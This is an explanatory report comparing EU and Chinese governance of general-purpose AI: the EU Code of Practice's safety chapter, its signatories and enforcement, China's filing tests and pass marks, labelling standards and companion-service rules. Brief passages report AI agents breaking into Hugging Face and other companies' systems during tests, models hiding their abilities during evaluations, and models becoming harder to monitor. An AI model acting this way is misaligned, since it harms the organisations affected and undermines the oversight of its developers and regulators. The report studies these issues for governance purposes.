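Four working groups drafted the code. One dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three with risk assessment, technical safeguards and governance, according to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The chairs of the three groups on systemic risk were the AI researcher Matthias Samwald, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Marta Ziosi, one of the vice-chairs, also led the 2025 and 2026 studies that compared frontier practice with risk management standards.

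The process had more than 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and civil society groups, according to one participant's web page, *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. They commented on three drafts, and the chairs revised the text after each round. National standards bodies had no vote, and the chairs did not need consensus. The work took a little over nine months from the first meeting in September 2024, compared with 41 months from request to citation for EN 18286. The code still missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025 by ten weeks.

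### What the safety and security chapter requires

The transparency and copyright chapters help providers comply with Article 53, and the safety and security chapter helps them comply with Article 55. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments for providers of models with systemic risk.

A signatory begins by writing a Safety and Security Framework that describes how it will assess risks, which safeguards each level of risk will require, and when it expects its models to exceed the highest level they have reached so far. The company must approve the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. The company reviews the framework at least once a year and records the reason for every change, so the AI Office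 can see why it has loosened its rules.

To identify risks, every signatory must consider four in particular:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

It must also look for other risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and write scenarios showing how each risk could lead to harm.

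For the analysis, the company collects outside information such as incident data and expert opinion, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. It may give the estimate in words, so the hypothetical developer in the earlier biological example, whose estimates ranged from 0.001 to 500 added deaths a year, could write "unlikely" and "high impact" and still follow the code.

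The rules on testing are stricter. Evaluators must give the model at least the tools and computing power that a capable attacker would use, and they must guard against the model hiding its abilities during a test. Other researchers should be able to reproduce the results. The evaluators also need access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, if one exists. They need enough time as well. Under the code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

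The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four named risks, it defines measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It must explain why these tiers keep the risk acceptable and must add a safety margin for uncertainty. If the risk is not acceptable, the company may not proceed until it has improved its safeguards and repeated the assessment.

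The chapter sets neither an acceptable level of risk nor the size of the margin. Each signatory chooses both and has to justify them.

#### Security and outside checks

To meet the code's minimum security goal, a company must protect its unreleased models from insiders and from outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. Such a group closely matches the attacker that RAND's third security level is meant to stop. Anthropic recommends the fourth level to the industry for two of its own thresholds. An appendix to the code lists measures such as 256-bit encryption of stored weights and a check at least every six months on who may use them. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

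The code's security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, because there is little reason to protect a weaker model when a stronger one is publicly available. But this means a developer that releases a powerful open model removes the code's security duties from weaker closed models, even if that developer never signed the code.

Independent outside evaluators must also assess the model before release. The company can skip this step if the model is similar to one that counts as safe, or if it found no qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. After release, the company must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access. It may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules, and it normally may not delay publication by more than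 30 business days. These requirements go well beyond the company frameworks of 2025.

The company puts the results into a Model Report, which it gives to the AI Office by the time it releases the model. The report must explain in detail why the company considers the risks acceptable and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must still submit its explanation of why the risks are acceptable on time. The company doesn't have to publish the full report, but it must publish a summary where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

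The time allowed for a first incident report depends on the harm and starts when the company learns that its model was involved.

| Incident | First report to the AI Office within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Someone's death | 10 days |
| Serious damage to property, the environment or someone's health, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

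The company updates an unresolved report at least every four weeks and sends a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

### Where these elements came from

The drafters did not name the origin of each element. The next table lists the closest precedent for each, inferred by comparing the chapter with older company frameworks, standards and laws.

| Element of the chapter | Closest precedent |
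|---|---|
| A written safety framework for each developer | Company frameworks and the Seoul commitments |
| Capability tiers linked to safeguards | Company frameworks |
| Quick tests that can trigger a full assessment | Anthropic's and Microsoft's frameworks |
| Protection of model weights | Company frameworks and RAND's report |
| Identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating risk in a cycle | ISO 31000 |
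| Risk as the probability and severity of harm | ISO/IEC Guide 51, through the AI Act |
| Different people to manage and oversee risk | ISO 31000 |
| Most incident deadlines | The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems |

The chapter thus combines a company document with a risk manager's procedure, and the two are not fully consistent. A company must estimate probability and severity, but it may still define its tiers by capability alone, a practice that Ziosi and colleagues identified as conflicting with established risk management.

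In this chapter, as in the voluntary frameworks, standards matter most for security. The chapter names no ISO, IEC, CEN or NIST document, and the only technical standard it identifies by number appears to be 802.1X, the engineering association IEEE's standard for controlling who can connect to a network. It refers to international standards in general terms in two main places. Under an introductory recital, signatories "may be able to rely on international standards" to the extent that these cover the chapter's provisions. In the Model Report, a company describes how far its security measures align with relevant international standards or with other guidance, such as RAND's report.

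"State of the art" appears far more often and sets the minimum for tests, risk modelling and the framework itself. The Commission's request for high-risk standards uses the term to mean accepted good practice, but the code uses it to mean the forefront of research, governance and technology. That goes beyond "best practice", which is what providers of these models accept as best. A signatory may therefore have to use a new test before its competitors do.

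This makes the code less likely to become outdated than a standard with fixed requirements. It also makes compliance harder to judge, because experts may disagree about what counts as state of the art.

### Who signed and who refused

By September 2026, 21 organisations had signed the whole code, according to the European Commission. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, along with smaller European companies such as Aleph Alpha. No large Chinese developer was among them. The AI Office chairs a taskforce where signatories meet to agree on how to apply the code.

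Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The second complaint has some basis, since the Act does not mention 30-day limits on delaying publication or five random samples. But Article 56 calls for detail that the Act lacks, and signing is voluntary. Meta is still subject to Article 55 if its models reach the threshold.

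xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions an overreach. It must show in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

### Standards work on general-purpose models

The Act requires the Commission to request standards for general-purpose models as well as for high-risk systems. By early December 2026, it seems not to have requested any for general-purpose models. According to MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, the Commission chose to test the code first. The European Commission's *Article 41* notes that the Commission could also write common specifications for these models if standards are missing, but it has not announced any.

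JTC 21's work under the current request concerns high-risk systems. ETSI and SC 42 have done more work relevant to general-purpose models, but neither wrote any of it to support Chapter V.

ETSI published EN 304 223 in January 2026. It sets out 13 principles for securing AI systems from design to end of use, and covers generative AI and threats such as training data poisoning (Help Net Security, *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*, 2026). A technical report applying these principles to generative AI was due to follow, with material on deepfakes, disinformation and copyright (IDM, *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems*, 2026). A developer could mention EN 304 223 in the security part of its Model Report, but the Commission has not cited the standard under the AI Act, so following it gives no presumption of conformity.

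In SC 42, Singapore has proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, on testing generative AI through benchmarks and red-teaming. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reports that the committee considered it in April and that the aim is to make results easier to reproduce and compare. The code requires reproducible tests without prescribing a method, so this standard could help signatories, though it would not define which results are too dangerous.

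### Enforcement since August 2026

Model providers' duties began in August 2025, but the AI Office could not fine them or demand information from them until 2 August 2026. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The Office sent its first requests for information within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, five days earlier than Mondaq does. His date may be more reliable, because he is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers and he quotes the document's title, "Simple request for information". Although the request is called "simple", the Commission can fine a model provider that fails to comply with it.

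One set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the Office. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed to dpa that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients.

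The safety questions followed incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. In July, agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The Indian Express reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that Commission officials said both developers had informed them before going public.

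By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, with several politicians and researchers, urged the EU to follow these requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. This suggests that by early December the Commission was still being cautious and had not gone beyond requests for information. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Chloé Touzet of SaferAI expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years".

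### From company to code and back to company

Under the code, the AI Office can receive a measure that a company chose before the code existed, as it does with OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons. OpenAI published the current version of the threshold in its voluntary Preparedness Framework in April 2025, three months before the code asked signatories for tiers based on capabilities. In May 2026, OpenAI included a tier that closely follows this threshold in its Frontier Governance Framework, which also summarises the document that the code requires. On 31 July, two days before enforcement began, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that the company had set out how its practices matched the code.

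In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the safety measures in the code's third draft with what leading companies already did or promised. Several of these researchers also study or rate the companies' frameworks, and some helped write the code. Expertise in this field is scarce, so some overlap is hard to avoid.

The main argument for this route is that it spreads practices at least one developer has already tried. Mistral AI had promised a safety framework in Seoul, but METR's index listed none. As a signatory of the code, Mistral must write one for any model with systemic risk and show it to the AI Office. The chapter may also influence practice outside Europe. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that it might indicate the norms that will shape global expectations.

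The drafters also added duties where the 2025 grading had found the companies weakest, such as protecting outside evaluators, searching for unknown risks, and having a senior executive who monitors risk without also running research or products. A committee starting from ISO 31000 would probably have taken longer and might have omitted tests for dangerous abilities.

However, an approach that has been tried is not necessarily proven. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the code and had two of the most detailed frameworks, yet their models broke into other organisations' systems. The code may have limited the damage or sped up the reports, but there is no public evidence either way.

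Critics can point out that the companies still set the tiers, the safety margin and the level of acceptable risk. "Best practice" means what providers accept, so it could become weaker if they all lowered their expectations. A model released before July 2025 can also count as a safe reference without going through the code's assessment, as long as there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A new model may then skip outside evaluation if it is no more capable than the reference model and has no other important differences from it.

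The open letter makes the related criticism that the hardest duties depend on companies' own declarations. Its signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results independently. Otherwise, the AI Office can see whether a Model Report is complete but may struggle to tell whether it is accurate.

The critics are most persuasive about acceptable risk, because neither the Act nor the code sets a limit that a company must respect. Companies are more constrained in testing, where they must use state-of-the-art methods. If an outside researcher develops a better test, the AI Office can ask a company why it ignored that test.

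Companies could still set their own risk limits under a harmonised standard if a committee copied the code's present wording into it and the Commission cited the standard. The AI Office would then also have to overcome a presumption of conformity before it could object. As long as nobody can say how much risk is acceptable, the code's weaker legal status leaves the AI Office freer to reject the limits a company sets.

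## How a Chinese technical standard becomes a condition for launching a service

The European code of practice lets companies decide how much risk is acceptable. In China, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public must test it against fixed pass marks set by a formally voluntary standard. For example, at least 90% of the model's answers to a set of test questions must be free of 31 listed risks.

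### From the Interim Measures to a set of tests

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the Interim Measures with six other national bodies in July 2023. The measures impose broad duties, including respect for "core socialist values", according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

Article 17 requires the security assessment but left its process and criteria unclear, as the Geopolitechs newsletter article *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* points out. A provider could not tell from the Measures how many bad answers would make a service fail.

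In February 2024, TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, supplied the missing tests in a technical document, TC260-003. An English translation appears in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024). According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, TC260 chose this form because companies urgently needed a way to comply and a technical document does not require an open call for drafters.

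TC260 then turned the document into a national standard, releasing a draft in May 2024. The authorities issued the final text, GB/T 45654-2025, in April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET's English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), is 44 pages long, and 25 of those pages are a manual for assessors.

### How filing makes the tests binding in practice

Neither TC260-003 nor GB/T 45654-2025 is binding on its own. They gain force through the filing that the Interim Measures require.

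Suppose a company in Hangzhou builds a general chatbot that could influence public opinion. It can do the safety assessment itself or hire an outside firm. Under TC260-003, the assessor goes through every provision on training data, the model, safety measures and test materials, and marks each one "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable". The company submits the assessment report, with evidence, as part of its filing to the local cyberspace office, and the CAC completes the filing at national level. Launching the chatbot without filing would break the Interim Measures, not the standard.

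TC260-003 let a company use a different safeguard if the company explained it in detail and proved that it was equally effective. A company that had tried and failed to meet a provision had to describe what it had done and how it planned to comply. The report ended with an overall conclusion on whether the company met the requirements fully, partially or not at all.

TC260-003 does not specify whether officials may accept a filing that only partly meets the requirements. A company in a hurry therefore has good reason to pass every test instead of arguing for an alternative. Geopolitechs counts TC260-003 among the provisional rules that companies widely follow because regulators favour them.

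If a company assessed itself, TC260-003 required people in three roles to vouch for the results by signing the report: the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the whole assessment and the person in charge of the legal part. One person could sign in two roles if the report included a note about it.

A company gets less legal protection from passing these tests than it would from following a cited European standard. Neither Chinese text guarantees that a company's filing will succeed if it passes every test, and neither requires an authority to prove that the company falls short.

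A company whose application only calls a model that another provider has already filed registers the application with the local cyberspace office instead of making a national filing. Some providers must also file their algorithms under rules from 2022 and 2023 on recommendation systems and synthetic media, as Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026) explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*.

### The list of risks

Both versions use the same list of 31 risks. The provider writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with a minimum number for each risk.

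| Group | Risks | Examples | Questions per risk, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Incitement to subvert state power, terrorism, pornography, harmful false information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, revealing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to health | 20 |
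| Failures in services with higher safety needs | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless medical information | 20 |

The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the provider chooses the subjects of the other 870. It should update the bank at least once a month. It also keeps a library of at least 10,000 keywords for finding harmful content and updates it weekly.

CSET wrote in its introduction to the May 2024 draft that the standard focused mainly on content the Communist Party finds objectionable, from pornography and hate speech to criticism of its monopoly on power. The final list fits that description, though much of it, such as discrimination and privacy, would also concern regulators elsewhere. None of the 31 risks specifically covers help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, which are central to company safety frameworks.

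### Checking the training data

A provider checks a sample from each data source before collecting from it. A source can be a web domain, a data supplier or an open dataset. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful, the provider may not collect from that source. The provider checks again after collection and may not train on data from a source that exceeds the limit.

If the Hangzhou company sampled 1,000 pages from a web forum and found 60 bad ones, it would have to leave out the whole forum, including the acceptable pages. If it found 40, it could use the forum but would still have to filter the data before training.

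The manual for assessors then sets two checks on the filtered data. People examine at least 4,000 items of each type of data the model uses (text, images, audio or video), and at least 96% must be acceptable. Automated tools check at least 10% of each type, and at least 98% must be acceptable.

### Testing answers and refusals

To test the model's answers, the provider draws at least 1,000 questions from its bank. People judge the answers, and at least 90% must contain none of the 31 risks. The provider also runs an automated check with the same minimum sample and pass mark.

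The pass mark applies to the model's output before any other processing, so the company cannot pass by adding a filter that catches bad answers before users see them. The mark may be only 90% partly because the finished service will normally have such filters as well.

The 90% pass mark applies to the overall score, and the standard sets no separate mark for each risk. In a bank of 2,000 questions with 50 on one risk, a model could get all 50 wrong and still score 97.5% if it answered the rest correctly. An official would have to look at the individual answers to notice the problem.

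A model could also score well by refusing to answer, because a bare refusal contains no incitement or pornography. The provider therefore needs two more banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. In samples of at least 300 questions from each bank, the model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second.

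The questions the model should answer cover China's political system, beliefs, history and national heroes, as well as subjects such as gender and health. A company that trained its chatbot to avoid Chinese politics altogether would probably fail. The chatbot has to discuss these subjects without producing content on the list, which is harder than blocking them.

### The chance that a model below the mark passes

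Suppose the true share of acceptable answers from the Hangzhou company's model is 89%, one percentage point below the pass mark. In a random draw of 1,000 questions, the model will give 890 acceptable answers on average, but it needs 900 to pass. The standard deviation, which measures how much the result varies between draws, is the square root of 1,000 × 0.89 × 0.11, or about 9.9 answers. The model therefore has to score about one standard deviation above its average, and it has about a 17% chance of doing so.

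| True share of acceptable answers | Chance of passing one check with 1,000 questions |
|---|---|
| 88% | 3% |
| 89% | 17% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 91% | 88% |
| 92% | 99% |

This calculation assumes that the questions come from a very large bank. If the bank has only 2,000 questions, a draw of 1,000 covers half of them, and the chance of passing falls to about 9% for a model that would answer exactly 89% of the bank acceptably.

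The automated check makes a lucky pass less likely. If the tools classified answers exactly as people do and were run on a separate large sample, the 89% model would pass both checks only about 3% of the time. But the tools may miss harmful answers that contain no suspicious words. Neither version of the text limits the number of attempts. With five separate samples, the model would pass the manual check at least once about 60% of the time.

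Luck matters more in the refusal tests because the samples are smaller. A model that refuses 94% of the questions it should refuse has about a 28% chance of refusing at least 95% in a sample of 300.

The choice of questions could affect the score much more than luck does. The provider writes its own question bank, and easy questions could raise its score by far more than one percentage point. Officials and outside assessors may also use the standard as a reference, so they could check a suspicious result with their own questions.

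### What changed in the national standard

TC260 kept the main pass marks from TC260-003 in GB/T 45654-2025, but moved many of the details to an appendix and dropped several clauses.

| Subject | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| List of 31 risks | Normative appendix | Appendix for reference |
| Sizes of question banks and samples | Main text | Appendix for reference |
| Pass marks for filtered data and refusals | Main text | Appendix for reference |
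| Checks on the model's answers | By people, by keywords and by a classification model | By people and by automated tools |
| Use of another company's foundation model | Only if that model has been filed | No such clause |
| Users who repeatedly enter banned content | Suspension after three times in a row or five in a day | The provider sets and announces the limit |
| Security of the chip supply | Provider must assess it | No such clause |
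| Backdoors hidden in the model | No specific clause | Regular inspections |
| Models that run on a phone or other device | No specific clause | Safety module and updates |

The 5% limit on data sources and the 90% mark for answers remain requirements in the main text. The other figures now have a weaker formal status, but the new appendix makes them easier to check. For each subject, it lists the records to examine, what the assessor should find and when to record a failure. The assessor interviews staff too, for example to see whether the person responsible for intellectual property understands the job. The new standard does not include the old rules on the three signatures and the overall conclusion, so the filing authorities would have to set their own.

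Geopolitechs warned in 2024 that the clause on foundation models could hurt Chinese start-ups building on Llama 2, Meta's open model, because they could use only filed models for public services. Dropping the clause may not help them much, because the simpler local registration is still only for applications that call a filed model. A start-up using an unfiled model would presumably need a national filing.

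TC260 also dropped a paragraph on long-term risks, so the standard that supports filing no longer covers them. The paragraph, in TC260-003, called for caution about AI that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and for attention to AI that could help write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. It was in the general provisions, outside the chapters that a provider had to assess, so it never led to a test.

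### How many services have been filed

The CAC publishes running totals of completed filings and registrations.

| Date | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Providers completed 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. The latest figures come from the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), and the August figures come from ABC Color. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals for the end of 2025 and the increases during that year. The 2024 figures are those totals minus the increases.

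The totals do not equal the number of models or companies. They also include only successful applications, so they do not show how many applications failed or how many companies gave up.

Apple's experience suggests that filing can take a long time. Apple completed the filing for Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, on 8 July 2026, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號，包括Apple智能、通義萬相、通義千問* (2026). The filing number contains the digits 20250616. If these are the application date, 16 June 2025, Apple waited almost 13 months.

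### What local regulators add

Local offices handle the applications, and some help companies prepare. Beijing offers one-on-one guidance and had cut its average filing time to two months by February 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). By 28 October, providers in the city had completed 325 filings, about a quarter of the national total (Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026)).

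Local offices also look for violations after launch, as Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) describes. Beijing combines companies' own checks with regular patrols and technical screening. Zhejiang, the province that includes Hangzhou, had companies improve how their models interpret meaning and repeat tests often. Guangdong inspects companies on site and summons them to meetings.

Display rules, app stores and network licences also make it harder to avoid filing. A live application must display the name and number of the filed or registered model it uses, so users and officials can see whether either is missing. Huawei checks filings in its app store. In September 2026, several iPhone models received new Chinese network licences that list the filing numbers of Apple Intelligence and two Alibaba models. A company that ignored the filing rules could therefore lose access to app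 stores and customers before any regulator fined it.

### What is known about enforcement

In April 2026 the CAC began a four-month campaign against misuse of AI. HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息* lists failure to file or register as the campaign's first target and the safety of training data as its third. By early July, regulators had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other products, and had taken down nine open datasets.

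The 14,000 figure covers all kinds of violation, and the official summary does not show how many products lacked a filing. Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign* reports that the authorities removed all of these products, but Xinhua's Chinese text uses a broader word for the action taken, which could include orders to correct a fault.

Regulators have also acted against large companies. In April they warned ByteDance over missing labels on AI-generated content in three of its products (etnet's *【ＡＩ】內地網信部門查處多款字節AI產品，涉未落實生成合成內容標識要求*). In the second phase of the campaign, they told the companies behind Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie, four leading Chinese AI services, to check their own products and get better at blocking content harmful to minors (Yangchengpai's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条*, 2026).

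Local penalties in 2025 mainly concerned content safety and filing, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. Regulators can spot both problems by using the service and looking for its filing number, but they need access to the developer's records to check compliance with the rules on training data.

### Whether the stricter clauses are enforceable

CSET says it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter measures, given "the cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" in China's AI industry. It also notes that the final standard is much more detailed than the 2024 draft on preventing the use of personal information and copyrighted works in training data without permission.

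The rule on personal information shows why enforcement could be difficult. TC260-003 already required consent, but the new standard adds a way to check for it. An assessor draws at least 4,000 items from all the training data, and every item with personal information needs the person's consent or another legal basis. If one item in 1,000 lacked both, a sample of 4,000 would pass only about 2% of the time. A developer that collects billions of web pages would struggle to get the rate even that low. If officials applied the test strictly, they would probably have to reject many of the services they now accept, unless they interpreted "another legal basis" generously.

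Models change quickly, so users may be talking to one quite different from the version that passed the tests. After an important update, the company has to repeat the safety assessment internally, but the standard does not define "important" or require the company to submit the new results. In September and October 2026, the CAC recorded a change to the filing details of only one service, although more than 1,100 were already on its list. Some changes may not need recording, but developers almost certainly updated many more models than that.

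CSET's doubt is therefore convincing for training data and for updates after launch. It applies much less to the filing requirement, because officials can withhold a filing number and app stores can check for one. A company competing to release its chatbot first has a strong incentive to pass the tests quickly, but less incentive to keep meeting the standard once it has the number.

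## Mandatory, imported and voluntary standards in China

China's filing tests are based on GB/T 45654-2025, which is officially only a recommended standard. Chinese authorities can also make a standard compulsory for every company that sells the product or service it covers. They have done this for labels on AI-generated content, and in April 2026 TC260 was working on compulsory standards for AI companions and AI agents.

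### Mandatory and recommended standards in law

The Standardization Law defines the two kinds of national standard. The table follows AppInChina's *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), a translation of the latest revision. NPC Observer's *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* lists that revision as the current text.

| | Mandatory (GB) | Recommended (GB/T) |
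|---|---|---|
| Permitted subjects | Health, safety of life and property, national security, the environment, and basic needs of economic and social management | Basic and common needs, additions to mandatory standards, guidance for an industry |
| Who drafts | The responsible government department organises the drafting and may entrust it to a technical committee | A technical committee |
| Who approves | The State Council or a body it authorises | The Standardization Administration |
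| Effect | Companies must comply | The state encourages companies to comply |

Under Article 25, companies may not make, sell, import or provide anything that fails a mandatory standard. A company that breaks this rule may have to pay damages and face penalties under other laws, such as the Product Quality Law. The authorities also enter the breach in its credit record.

A recommended standard must not set lower requirements than a mandatory one on the same subject. If a future mandatory standard required 95% of a chatbot's answers to be acceptable, TC260 would have to raise the 90% pass mark in GB/T 45654-2025.

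Recommended standards can also bind a company that says it uses them. The law requires companies to announce which standards they follow, and their products and services must then meet the technical requirements of those standards. A company that fails to meet them can be liable to its customers. California's SB 53 has a similar effect when a developer names a standard in its safety framework.

### Labels on AI-generated content

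On 14 March 2025 the CAC and three other agencies published the Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). The Standardization Administration had issued the matching mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, two weeks earlier, and both took effect on 1 September. By contrast, TC260's first tests for generative AI providers came about seven months after the Interim Measures of 2023.

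The Measures require two kinds of label. An explicit label is one that people can see or hear. It is compulsory for services that could mislead the public, such as chatbots, cloned voices and face swaps. An implicit label is part of a file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with the file.

The next table compares the text in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) with the translated standard in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*.

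| Content | Labelling Measures | GB 45438-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A notice in or beside the text | The words "AI" and "generated" or "synthesised", or a raised "AI" |
| Images | A conspicuous notice | At an edge or corner, with letters at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side |
| Audio | A spoken or rhythmic notice | Words at normal speed, or the rhythm short-long-short-short, Morse code for "AI" |
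| Video | A conspicuous notice on the opening screen | At an edge or corner of the first frame, for at least two seconds, with the same minimum letter height as for images |
| Metadata | The nature of the content, the provider's name or code, and a reference number | A fixed format in a field named "AIGC" |
| Digital watermark | Encouraged | Permitted but not required |

Suppose the Hangzhou company's chatbot produces a 1,080 by 1,920 pixel picture of a flood. The letters on the label must be at least 54 pixels high. The company enters the code 1 in the metadata to show that AI generated the content. If a user posts the picture on a social media platform, the platform must check the metadata and add its own notice.

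If the user posts a screenshot instead, the metadata will usually be missing. The platform must rely on the user to declare that AI generated the picture (code 2, "may be" generated) or look for signs of AI generation (code 3, "suspected"). The Measures ban malicious removal of labels and tools for removing them, but someone who wants to deceive can still take a screenshot and crop out the visible label. Users may also ask the provider for a copy without a visible label. The provider may agree if it explains the user's responsibilities and keeps the logs for at least six months.

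Article 11 of the Measures requires providers to comply with "the requirements of mandatory national standards" but gives no number or title. The Standardization Administration can therefore replace GB 45438-2025 without anyone having to amend the Measures. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission would have to cite the new standard first.

GB 45438-2025 would bind companies even without Article 11, because the Standardization Law bans services that fail a mandatory standard. Article 11 probably makes enforcement easier, since the CAC can treat a breach of the standard as a breach of its own rules. Providers must also submit material on their labels when they file an algorithm or carry out a safety assessment, and app stores must check that material before accepting a generative AI app.

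Geopolitechs writes that mandatory standards have an authority "almost equivalent to law" and can matter more than the law to compliance staff. The claim about compliance staff is convincing here, because the Measures do not specify how large a label should be. But labels are an easy subject for a standard, because letter height is easy to measure.

### Chinese editions of international standards

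China can adopt an international standard in identical or modified form. An identical adoption keeps the technical content and structure and allows only small editorial changes. A modified adoption contains technical changes, which the text must identify and explain. Under the Standardization Law, the state must consider China's conditions when it adopts international standards, so drafters have a legal basis for changes.

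The Chinese edition of ISO/IEC 42001 is *GB/T 45081-2024*. It was published and took effect on 28 November 2024, more than 15 months before the European edition appeared. Its title page refers to the 2023 international standard, and it seems to be an identical adoption. A Chinese company that follows it would therefore run much the same management system as a company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 elsewhere.

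China published its own AI terminology standard, GB/T 41867-2022, in the same year as ISO/IEC 22989. It appears to be a national text rather than an adoption of the international one. Chinese regulators also define terms in the rules themselves, as the Labelling Measures do for "AI-generated synthetic content".

No Chinese AI rule appears to depend on either international standard. The Labelling Measures refer only to mandatory standards, and GB/T 45081-2024 and GB/T 41867-2022 are recommended ones. To apply GB 45438-2025, a company needs only one other standard, GB 18030, which covers the encoding of Chinese characters. A company might use its management system to organise the paperwork for a filing, but a certificate for that system cannot replace the tests of its model's answers.

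The Chinese edition of ISO/IEC 42001 therefore seems to be mainly for certification and trade. A Chinese software exporter can show a foreign customer that it follows a management standard the customer knows.

### Rules on human-like services

In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued rules on AI services that imitate a person's character and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as virtual friends and partners. The rules took effect on 15 July. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises the main duties:

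- Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and need a guardian's consent to offer other human-like services to children under 14.
- They must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use.
- They must let users leave without trying to prolong the conversation.
- They must carry out a safety assessment before launch, and when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

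The agencies softened several parts of the December 2025 draft in the final text. Before that text appeared, Singer and Sheehan (2026) predicted in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* that the CAC would weaken or remove the draft's rule on training data, because nearly all Chinese AI companies train their models on users' conversations.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final rules, April 2026 |
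|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emotional interaction | Continuing emotional interaction |
| Training on conversations | Consent for all interaction data | Separate consent for sensitive personal information |
| User clearly mentions self-harm | A person takes over the conversation | The provider offers help and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
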